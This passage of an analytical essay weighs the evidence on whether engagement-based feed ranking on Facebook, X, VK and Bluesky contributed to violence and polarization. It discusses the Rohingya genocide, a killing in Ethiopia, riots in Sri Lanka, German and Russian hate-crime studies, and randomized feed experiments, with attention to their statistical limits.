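Amnesty International goes further and claims that the algorithms delivered incitement to the people most likely to act on it. To show that, a researcher would have to compare what perpetrators saw on Facebook with what other users saw, and nothing in the table does so. The ranker probably increased the reach of anti-Rohingya posts in 2017, but it is much less certain whether it increased the number of people killed.

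### The data that would settle it

Some of the necessary records may still exist, because Facebook said in 2018 that it had preserved the data from the accounts and pages it removed. Four kinds of data would be especially useful.

1. **Views by route.** Facebook could count how often people in Myanmar saw anti-Rohingya posts in 2016 and 2017, and how each post reached them: from a page they followed, a friend's share, a group, a recommendation or an advertisement. The army and Ma Ba Tha both paid to promote posts, so advertising needs a separate count.

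2. **The posts each feed could have shown.** With a sample of users' candidate posts, researchers could put them in order of date and count how many hateful ones would have appeared near the top. The result would probably understate the ranker's effect, since the candidates would include posts that friends had shared only because the ranker had shown them.

3. **Old experiments.** If Facebook tested a different ranking method on some users in Myanmar during those years, the results could show how much hatred each version displayed. Comparing the groups would avoid most of the guesswork, although users in one group could still influence friends in the other.

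4. **Local exposure and local violence.** David Yanagizawa's study of the Rwandan genocide, which Amnesty International cites, found that killings were 65–77% higher in villages that received a radio station known for hate propaganda. A similar study of Myanmar could compare villages with and without mobile coverage.

Comparing connected and unconnected villages would measure the effect of having Facebook, or the internet in general, but it would not isolate the effect of the ranker, because most of the propaganda would have been there with any ranker. It also could not explain why the generals launched the operation, since their order applied to both kinds of village. At best, it could show whether exposure made local civilians more willing to join in.

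Outsiders cannot obtain most of these data. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) was partly meant to measure how much platforms amplify hatred. After months of monitoring, the organization abandoned that part because the platforms did not release enough information for a reliable result.

### Acute violence after years of exposure

Commanders planned the 2017 operation in Rakhine and soldiers carried it out. Each massacre was an incident with a place, a date and identifiable victims, so the killings were not diffuse aggregate harm.

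The exposure to hostile posts before the massacres fits the definition of diffuse aggregate harm better. Millions of people saw such posts over about five years, and few of the posts can have made much difference on their own. Part of the resulting harm did not depend on the massacres. A Rohingya schoolteacher told Amnesty International that his community had lived peacefully with its neighbours until religious leaders and the government began spreading hate on Facebook. If the feed made millions of people slightly more hostile to the Rohingya, the total loss of safety and ordinary decency could have been serious even without the massacres.

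The exposure might also have contributed to the killings by increasing public support for the army's use of force. Rio observes that this support was overwhelming in 2017, and argues that years of campaigns on Facebook helped build it. Suppose the generals would have held back if support had fallen below some level. A small increase from the ranker could have been decisive if support was only just above that level, but if it was far above, removing the ranker would not have changed their decision.

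The generals may not have needed much help from Facebook. The authorities had discriminated against the Rohingya for decades, and Human Rights Watch was already writing about a "cycle of exodus" in 1996. The army was also used to ruling without public support, so it is unclear whether public opinion would have restrained it. But the 2017 expulsion also relied on local civilians, whose willingness to take part may have depended more on what they had read.

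Myanmar also differs from the standard picture of diffuse harm because people noticed the harm. The Mandalay riots, three years before the expulsion, were clearly an incident, and activists travelled to California to explain what might happen next. An official who looked only for incidents would still have had a reason to investigate Facebook in 2014.

The four causes also fit the definition to different degrees. Only the ranker could have done harm while working as its designers intended, and its contribution is the one that nobody has measured. The army's network was deliberate misuse, the lack of moderators was a failure to enforce a rule that Facebook already had, and hatred of the Rohingya existed before the platform.

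### Moderation since the violence

Facebook now removes more than half of the worst posts, if the sample in the Human Rights Myanmar study is representative. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the organization found 232 Facebook posts that it judged serious enough to restrict under international law, 57% of which targeted the Rohingya. Researchers monitored each post for a month, reported those still online, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

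| Stage | Posts removed | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| First month, without reports from the researchers | 132 | 100 |
| After the researchers' reports | 3 | 97 |
| After their appeals | 13 | 84 |

More than a third of the posts were still online after all three stages. Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the researchers submitted them, which suggests that its systems may close some reports automatically at a deadline. Human Rights Myanmar could not confirm this. It also could not tell how many of the first 132 posts were deleted by their own writers. Its sample does not represent all hate speech in the country, and it excludes the most dangerous posts, which the researchers reported at once instead of leaving them online for a month.

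The study's one observation about recommendations is that new accounts soon began to receive discriminatory posts after the researchers searched for material about ethnic or religious groups. This indicates that someone looking for hateful posts can easily get more of them, but not that the system recommends them to people who aren't looking for them.

Moderation has weakened worldwide. Facebook removed 12.2 million posts for hateful conduct in the second half of 2024. After Mark Zuckerberg announced a policy of "more speech and fewer mistakes", it removed 2.5 million in the second half of 2025. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) reports that online hatred of Rohingya refugees is surging in the Southeast Asian countries where they live.

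### Myanmar and Meta in court

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice ruled on November 19 that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. According to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026), this was the first time the UN's highest court had condemned a state for genocide. The court discussed a "Facebook military network" in its evidence on hate speech, which it treated as relevant to whether Myanmar intended genocide. LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) reports that the court found that hate speech and decades of discrimination contributed to the genocidal acts. This strengthens the case that the army's propaganda mattered. However, the court hears disputes between states, so it could not rule on whether Meta was liable.

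Rohingya refugees sued Meta in Britain and the United States in December 2021. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* reports that the first plaintiff in the American case fled Myanmar after soldiers detained her father in 2012, and that another refugee later joined her. They alleged that Facebook's algorithms promoted hate speech against the Rohingya. Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) add the allegations that Facebook arranged for phones to come with its app and that it adjusted its algorithms to "boost" negative posts for engagement and advertising revenue.

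The trial court dismissed the refugees' case without mentioning Section 230, the US law that protects online companies from claims treating them as the publisher of what their users post (Goldman, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*). On appeal, the Ninth Circuit ruled on April 28 in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) that Section 230 barred the refugees' claims, including the claim about Facebook's design. The refugees had also tried to avoid the law by asking the court to apply foreign law. According to *Ninth Circuit shuts down Section 230 argument*, the decision rules out that approach for now but leaves open a constitutional question about it. The refugees then asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request (Law360, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

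The American courts dismissed the suit without a trial, so they never had to decide whether the ranker had contributed to the violence. The litigation may even have delayed an answer. When Amnesty International asked Meta in 2022 what it had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms from amplifying hatred, Meta said it could not provide information about that period because of the lawsuits.

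## Social media and violence in other countries

Critics have also blamed Facebook for attacks on minorities outside Myanmar. Investigators in Ethiopia and Sri Lanka documented what people posted and what happened next in particular cases, but they could not establish what would have happened without the platform. Economists have instead estimated how much violence a platform added by comparing places in Germany and Russia with heavier and lighter social media use, although this method cannot identify which attacks the platform caused.

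### A killing in Ethiopia

Meareg Amare was a chemistry professor in the Ethiopian city of Bahir Dar during the 2020–2022 war between the government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF). In October 2021, a viral Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the TPLF. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes how users called him a "snake" and some urged others to act before the posts warned him. On November 3, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

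*Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'* (Goldberg, 2026) adds that users had published his department and home address. In *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026), his son, Abrham Meareg, says that he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and that the company did nothing.

The posts named a target and said where to find him, so they plausibly contributed to his death. As in Myanmar, the ranker's role is less clear without records of which posts the killers saw and how those posts reached them. Leaving the posts online was also a moderation failure at a specific time, so an official looking for incidents could find it.

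Amnesty International's *'A death sentence for my father'* (2023) takes its title from the killing. Amnesty concluded that Meta had contributed to serious abuses against Tigrayans (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amnesty exposes Meta's alleged role in facilitating human rights abuses*, 2023). It blamed Meta's algorithms and business practices, and found that the company had done too little despite repeated warnings from Ethiopian civil society groups and human rights experts (Addis Standard, *Amnesty International exposes Facebook's role in human rights abuses in Ethiopia*).

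Gathimba, a critic of Meta, writes that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removal would have lowered its measure of "meaningful social interactions". If she is right, weak moderation and engagement ranking in Ethiopia were linked, because the company's engagement target also gave it a reason to leave hateful posts up.

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. His co-petitioners were the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization, and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty adviser whom Facebook users had falsely called a TPLF agent. Meta replied that it was not registered in Kenya and that its terms of service sent such disputes to American courts. In April 2025 the High Court ruled that it could hear the case because moderators in Nairobi were reviewing Facebook content when the petitioners filed it. The next hearing, set for November 12, 2026, was to consider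 only whether the petitioners could add new evidence. The court has not ruled on whether Facebook's algorithms amplified the posts.

### Riots and an apology in Sri Lanka

In late February 2018, anti-Muslim riots broke out in the Sri Lankan town of Ampara. Facebook's *Sri Lanka Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2020) cites a road-rage incident as the trigger but also mentions a viral video in which a Muslim restaurant owner supposedly admitted putting "sterilization pills" in Sinhala men's food. Mobs in the Kandy district then burned mosques, shops and homes. The government declared a state of emergency and blocked Facebook. Facebook counted two deaths and ten injuries, while The Jakarta Post's *Facebook apologizes for role in 2018 Sri Lanka unrest* (2020) reported at least three deaths and 20 injuries.

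Facebook commissioned the consultancy Article One to investigate. The consultants interviewed 29 civil society organizations and other experts, and observed focus groups with 150 users. Article One's *Assessing the Human Rights Impact of the Facebook Platform in Sri Lanka* (2018) concludes that the platform helped spread rumours and hate speech, which "may have led" to violence. Most of the organizations said they had been trying to alert Facebook to misuse since as early as 2009, and that the company was largely unresponsive until the government blocked the platform.

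The assessment's only finding about ranking is that algorithms designed to drive engagement, which Facebook had since phased out, "potentially" made the harm worse. The consultants relied on interviews and did not measure how far hateful posts would have spread under another ranking method. Most people they consulted, including human rights advocates, still thought Facebook was valuable to the country if the company managed it properly.

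When Facebook released the findings in May 2020, it apologized for the "very real human rights impacts" of users' misuse of its platform, but did not concede that its ranker had promoted the rumours. Some content spread without a ranker on WhatsApp, Facebook's private messaging service, and Facebook acknowledged that this content may also have helped stoke the violence. It later limited the forwarding of highly forwarded WhatsApp messages to one chat at a time, which by its own figures cut their spread by 70%.

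### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany between January 2015 and early 2017. Most were damage to refugee homes, but 534 were assaults and 225 were arson. They tested whether attacks rose more in places with heavy far-right Facebook use during weeks when people talked a lot about refugees online.

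They measured the topic's prominence by counting posts that contained the German word for "refugee" on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), an anti-immigration party. They measured local use as the share of residents active on that page. They adjusted for each municipality's usual level of attacks and each week's national average, so the result could not be explained by some towns always being more violent or by attacks rising nationwide in a particular week.

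When posts about refugees went from one standard deviation below average to one above, attacks rose more in cities with heavier use of the AfD page. Between two cities one standard deviation apart in their use of the page, as Bochum and Hannover roughly are, the increases differed by 35% of the average attack rate.

Places with many AfD page users might differ in other ways, so Müller and Schwarz also looked at what happened when people lost access. In the 313 cases where a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week, there were about 70% fewer attacks than average, and attacks no longer increased when there were more posts about refugees. The link with posts also disappeared during eight major Facebook outages, when the rest of the internet still worked. If attacks had only been prompting people to post, an outage should have reduced the posts and left the attacks unchanged.

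But the result for local outages is based on very few events. At the average rate, 313 such cases would include only about two attacks, so a large percentage drop could easily be luck. To check for this, Müller and Schwarz generated 500 sets of random "outages", and 97% of them gave a weaker result than the real ones. Chance is therefore a less likely explanation, but the 70% figure is still imprecise.

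An earlier draft drew wide press coverage and criticism in 2018. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) objected that a single event could increase both posts and attacks, as the New Year harassment of women in Cologne may have done. Removing the national average only partly answers this objection, because such an event might anger people more in far-right towns even without Facebook. The outages answer it better, but Marginal Revolution suggested that they might have had an effect because attackers use Facebook to organize. Facebook would then have contributed to the attacks without making anyone more hostile.

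Another complaint was that the economists measured general Facebook use by counting people active on the page of Nutella, the chocolate spread. They could locate only 21,915 of these people, or about five per municipality. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that they would have used local data on Facebook use if any had existed. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018) reported that the statistician Dean Eckles was concerned that all the paper's extra checks had supported its thesis, since good checks should test a result until it fails. It also noted that an estimate fell from 50% in one draft to 35% in the next.

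Müller and Schwarz (2021) kept the outage comparison in the version published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*. They have claimed only that Facebook can spread hatred that has other sources, not that it creates hatred. In 2018 they estimated that this effect accounted for a tenth of all anti-refugee violence, which would be about 330 incidents. Although each incident was visible when it happened, nobody could identify which ones were due to the effect.

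Müller and Schwarz (2023) found similar evidence in the United States. In *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, they used the head start that some counties got when Twitter gained many of its first users at a festival in 2007. Counties with more Twitter use had more anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries. Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* and confirmed that a one standard deviation increase in Twitter use was associated with 32% more hate crimes. The replication confirms the calculations, but the causal claim still depends on the assumption that the festival's influence was unrelated to other causes of hate crime.

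### VK and hate crime in Russia

The German study compares one week with another, so it may show only the timing of attacks. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Social Media and Xenophobia* that attackers might choose days with more hateful content, leaving the total number of attacks unchanged. Their own study covers VK, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, from 2007 to 2015.

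Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University. At first people could join only by invitation through a student forum. Durov's fellow students drew in friends and relatives at home, so cities that happened to have sent more students in those years had more VK users long afterwards. The number of students a city sent a few years earlier or later did not predict VK use, which suggests that the city's general ties to the university were not responsible. Bursztyn and colleagues could therefore use the number of Durov's fellow students from each city to isolate differences in VK use that were unrelated to local hatred.

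They combined this with records of violent hate crimes in 625 cities, collected by SOVA, an independent Russian organization. They measured earlier prejudice by each city's 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly xenophobic party. They also surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities in 2018. Half of the respondents received a list of four harmless statements, and the other half received the same list plus "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." People reported only how many statements they agreed with, so the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agreed with the fifth statement without revealing who they were.

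| Outcome | Estimated effect of 10% more VK users |
|---|---|
| Hate crimes where Rodina had its highest vote | +21.7% |
| Hate crimes where Rodina had its lowest vote | Close to zero |
| Hate crimes across all cities | No significant effect, but a large one is possible |
| People who dislike some ethnicities, by the list method | +9.5 percentage points |
| The same, respondents younger than the median | +21.3 percentage points |
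| The same, older respondents | +4.3 percentage points |
| People who admit such dislike when asked directly | No increase |

The social network VK seems to have increased hate crime only where nationalism was already strong. A researcher who looked only at the average city could have concluded that it had no effect on violence. Bursztyn and colleagues propose that VK increased hate crime by letting users persuade one another and by helping people who were willing to attack someone find partners. The effect was stronger for crimes with several attackers, as one would expect if finding partners mattered, but ethnic crimes by lone attackers increased too.

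The survey estimate seems too large, though its direction may be right. If it held for larger differences, a city with twice as many VK users as a similar city would have over 60 percentage points more people who dislike some ethnicities, but only about 38% of all respondents did. The number of Durov's classmates is also a fairly weak predictor of VK use by the researchers' standard, which makes all their estimates less reliable.

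Another possible problem is that SOVA hears about more attacks in cities where people discuss them on VK. In that case, the apparent effect should be largest in small cities with few newspapers and grow as VK spreads. Bursztyn and colleagues found neither pattern. They also found no comparable effect in 2004–2006, before VK could have had one, but the records for those years are incomplete.

### Whole places and single users

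An experiment that changes individual users' feeds can miss much of the anger that people pass on to one another, a problem called interference. A comparison of whole cities can capture it. The comparison would also include the effect on a man without an account who hears a rumour from his brother, and an attack by two strangers who met in an online group.

Müller and Schwarz's method would miss any effect that is the same everywhere. If Facebook made all Germans slightly more hostile to refugees, their method would have removed that change along with the national average for each week.

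The greater limitation for judging feeds is that these studies, like a comparison of connected and unconnected villages in Myanmar, measure the effect of access to a whole platform and cannot isolate the effect of the ranker. Bursztyn and colleagues give two explanations for the Russian results, and neither depends on a ranker, since xenophobes could find and persuade one another on a site that showed every post in chronological order.

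Bursztyn and colleagues also cite research that found hate crimes fell after a German law made large platforms remove hateful posts. This suggests that content matters even when access stays the same, but removing a post is different from ranking it lower. To isolate the ranker's effect, a company could switch whole towns to a chronological feed at different times and count the attacks. Because attacks are so rare, the experiment would need a great many towns.

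### What this means for Myanmar

In Russia, VK appears to have done the most damage where prejudice was already widespread. This weakens the common defence of Facebook in Myanmar that hatred of the Rohingya was much older than the platform, and makes it more likely that Facebook increased violence by local civilians in Rakhine. The Russian results are less relevant to the army's decision to attack, since individuals and small groups, rather than soldiers under orders, committed most of the crimes that SOVA recorded.

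The same results make it harder to infer how much the ranker contributed. If bringing hostile people together is enough to increase violence, Facebook could have made the killings in Myanmar worse even with a chronological feed. Evidence that Facebook contributed to the violence is therefore weaker evidence that its engagement ranking did.

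## Experiments that change people's feeds

The studies of Germany and Russia measured the effect of a whole platform. To isolate the ranker's effect, researchers can give a randomly chosen group of users a different ranking, leave everyone else's feed unchanged, and later ask both groups the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the ranking.

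The main trials concern American politics and usually measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Researchers often measure this with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Before the 2020 presidential election, Meta agreed to run experiments on its platforms with 17 outside academics. It did not pay them and could not block publication. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), an independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had limited the researchers' independence by setting the agenda.

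*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one from September 24 to December 23. More than 20,000 Facebook users and about as many Instagram users took part.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, 48.1% of what they saw came from sources that shared their political leaning, compared with 53.7% in the ranked feed. They saw about half as much uncivil content, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, views on issues, knowledge about the election or voter turnout.

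This result may not apply to every chronological feed. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that it depends on which posts are eligible, and that a feed of only friends' original posts would probably perform very differently.

Another trial tested the theory that feeds polarize people by showing them mostly posts from those who agree with them. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. They lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning in the treatment group's feeds. The share of such posts fell to 36.2%, but none of eight political attitudes changed measurably. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, and seven of their eight estimates were within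 0.03 of zero. They also found no significant effect in any of 272 subgroup comparisons.

Removing reshared posts did not measurably reduce polarization. Participants who stopped seeing reshares knew less about the news, although Iyer notes that this difference was no longer significant once the researchers weighted the sample to represent Facebook's users. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quotes Wagner's simpler summary that removing reshares reduced political knowledge. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports another trial, in which removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effects.

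### Emergency measures during the trial

While the chronological-feed trial was running, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranker to limit misinformation about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had compared the chronological feed with an unusual version of the ranked one and had not reported the changes. In separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the trial.

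Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained about 59. If the emergency measures reduced such content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the trial, it would have contained 59/0.76, or about 78, without them. That is still 22% less than the chronological feed. This correction is rough, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and a surge of election rumours could have hidden part of the measures' effect. But it suggests that the critique weakens the finding about misinformation without reversing it.

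Courthouse News reported that the original authors replied in a letter when *Science* published the critique. Their paper had cautioned that another ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues thought this caution was insufficient because the comparison feed had changed during the experiment. Wagner said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

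The critique has a different implication for polarization. If the measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, people who switched away from it avoided less hostility than they normally would have, and the trial would understate the ordinary ranker's effect. The same applies to the trial by Nyhan and colleagues because it ran on the same dates. Bagchi and colleagues measured news viewing rather than attitudes, so the size of any understatement is unknown.

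### Moving hostile posts up or down on X

Later researchers changed feeds without a platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, built a browser extension that reorders a user's X feed before the user sees it. They recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. The trial lasted ten days, and feeds were left unchanged for the first three.

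An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains the method. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. In one experiment, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and participants saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, it added about 11 flagged posts a day, and participants saw 23% more of them.

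The table gives the differences from each experiment's control group on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the trial | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

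For comparison, partisan hostility in the United States has grown by less than one degree a year. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-degree improvement runs from 0.15 to 4.06. But the two experiments changed the feed in opposite directions and produced opposite effects of nearly equal size, which would be unlikely if neither effect were real. The effects on emotions had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants did not notice any change to their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

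Piccardi and colleagues may have found an effect where the Meta trials did not because their experiment targeted hostility, while the Meta trials changed the order or source of posts. Their participants also saw more political content, which made up about 32% of the posts in their feeds, compared with 6.9% of the content seen by the median Facebook user in 2020.

The experiment shows that ranking can affect how people feel about political opponents, but it did not test whether X's own ranker makes users more hostile. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts received more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts received no more than moderate ones. This suggests that an engagement ranker would promote hostile posts mainly because they are political. The earlier audit of Twitter suggests that its ranker promoted hostility more strongly than that.

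### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranker. In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users to stay on either X's ranked feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the trial, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

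| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |
| All political attitudes combined (positive means more conservative) | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |
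| Partisanship and affective polarization | No significant effect | No significant effect |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off were. ("Points" are percentage points.)

The ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% compared with 14.6%), more posts from political activists, and less than half as many from news organizations. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more conservative posts than those of people who had never switched. Users who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had found through it, so they continued to see much of the same material.

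This could explain why the chronological feed on Facebook did not change political attitudes. Users had already had years to choose friends, pages and groups with help from the ranking algorithm, and removing it for three months did not undo those choices.

However, the asymmetry may arise because people who choose a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues still found it after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality. The experiment that switched the algorithm on also included only about 1,200 people, and the shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

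A conservative shift is not a harm in itself, and a ranker that promoted liberal posts might have moved people the other way. Gauthier and colleagues also stress that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences, so the experiment can't show that optimizing for engagement caused the shift.

### Rankers built to reduce hostility

The Meta trials usually compared the ranked feed with a cruder one. A competition among researchers produced more ambitious alternatives. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five rankers on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. The trial ran for six months around the 2024 election, with the platforms' own rankings as the control.

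The first ranker promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second also moved insults and outrage down. The third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and the fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both groups would value. The fifth added news from 95 reputable outlets across the political spectrum.

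Together, the rankers reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. The largest reductions came from the ranker that also demoted outrage (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044). Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for opponents or support for partisan violence.

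The platforms lost little user time. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. But users reported slightly worse experiences, especially with the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes.

The reduction in polarization is plausible but uncertain. Stray and colleagues had ten primary outcomes, so one could have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. However, the estimates for all five rankers pointed towards less polarization. The extension also did not change the feeds on participants' phones, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

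If the estimate is right, the platforms' existing rankers leave people slightly more polarized than a workable alternative would, which is the relevant comparison for diffuse aggregate harm.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a newer, more direct test of what engagement ranking promotes. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users of Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, to one of three rankers for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with a chronological feed, the engagement ranker increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% afterwards.

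People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. But they did not post, like or share differently. A third ranker, which limited the reach of very frequent posters and toxic posts, reduced the outrage. After the election, its users enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Because the researchers wrote the engagement ranker themselves, hidden company rules cannot explain its effects. Bluesky's users lean left, however, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

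Researchers can also study a ranker without recruiting anyone, by programming accounts to watch videos with a certain political slant and recording what the platform recommends next. Such an audit shows whether the recommendations grow more partisan, but not whether a person would watch or believe them. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which an algorithm shows people ever more of what they already agree with. These findings count against the idea that recommenders generally trap people in one political camp, but they provide little evidence about hostility.

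### When everyone's feed changes

Interference can hide most of a ranker's effect from a small trial, because participants' friends, relatives and favourite politicians keep their old feeds.

Suppose an engagement ranker raises each user's polarization by 0.02 standard deviations through the user's own feed and by another 0.10 through everyone else's feeds (both numbers are invented). The second effect might come from friends who pass on what angered them and from politicians who write angrier posts because the ranker promotes such posts.

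| User's own feed | Everyone else's feeds | Polarization added to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Engagement | 0.12 |
| Chronological | Engagement | 0.10 |
| Engagement | Chronological | 0.02 |
| Chronological | Chronological | 0 |

A small trial compares the first two rows and finds an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. If the company changed everyone's feed, users would move from the first row to the last, and polarization would fall by 0.12. The difference matters most at the extremes. If polarization follows a bell curve, raising the average by 0.02 standard deviations puts about 5% more people beyond two standard deviations above the original mean, while raising it by 0.12 puts about 32% more there.

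A larger sample would not solve the problem. Suppose the company randomly gave half of all its users the chronological feed. In both groups, about half of each person's contacts would also have it, so other people's feeds would add 0.05 to everyone's polarization. Polarization would be 0.07 in the engagement group and 0.05 in the chronological group. The measured effect would still be 0.02, even though average polarization had fallen from 0.12 to 0.06. To see the full effect, the company would have to change the feed for whole communities that have little contact with one another.

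Producers are another source of interference. No politician or publisher will write differently because 1,256 people have a new ranker, but many might if the platform changed the ranker for everyone. Milli and colleagues make this point about the chronological-feed trial. Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to have a greater benefit once producers adapt, and they cite evidence that less polarized users like and share less polarizing content.

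Short experiments can also miss effects that build up over time. Tech Policy Press notes that surveys of stable attitudes generally do not respond to short-term changes in a product. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how years of Facebook use had already affected their participants. They found no difference between long-standing and newer users, which is some evidence against a large build-up, but there were few real newcomers to compare in 2020.

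### How large could the unseen effect be?

In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham, a former economist at Facebook and Twitter, tried to estimate the effects that the Meta trials missed. Cunningham estimated that the trials had found effects of less than 0.03 standard deviations on affective polarization, compared with a national increase of 1.1 over 40 years. After rough allowances for friends and family, longer exposure, the calmer feeds of 2020 and other factors, Cunningham thought the total effect was probably 10 to 20 times what the trials would measure.

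Multiplying 0.03 by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or between a quarter and just over half of the national increase. Cunningham calls the results consistent with social media causing the entire increase, which would require a multiplier of about 37. But 0.03 is an upper limit on the direct effect, and if that effect is zero, multiplying it still gives zero.

The true effects may instead be about as small as the measured ones. Nyhan and colleagues point out that political posts are a small part of what people see on Facebook, that Facebook is a small part of where they get information, and that persuasion is hard, especially during a bitter election. In *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* (Reissman 2024), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania similarly argue that online misinformation is less pervasive than pundits and the press suggest. *Disaggregating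 'Ideological Segregation'* cites research from 1967 for the idea that people mostly choose media they already agree with, and describes this as the conventional academic reason to expect little influence from the media.

The invented example also requires a lot of social influence. If the extra 0.10 came only from people passing anger on, each person would have to pass on five-sixths of the anger they received. The Bluesky trial gives little support for influence on that scale, since people who saw much more outrage did not post or share differently. The trial lasted only two months, and people can also pass on anger in conversation, but anyone who claims large hidden effects needs evidence for each causal step.

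There is also little sign that effects grow steadily with time. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, a week of less hostile feeds improved feelings towards the other party by about two degrees, while in a longer trial, six months of better rankers narrowed the gap between the parties by only 1.5 degrees. The trials tested different changes, and the change in the shorter one was more drastic. Still, if effects added up week after week, the effect in the longer trial should probably have been much larger.

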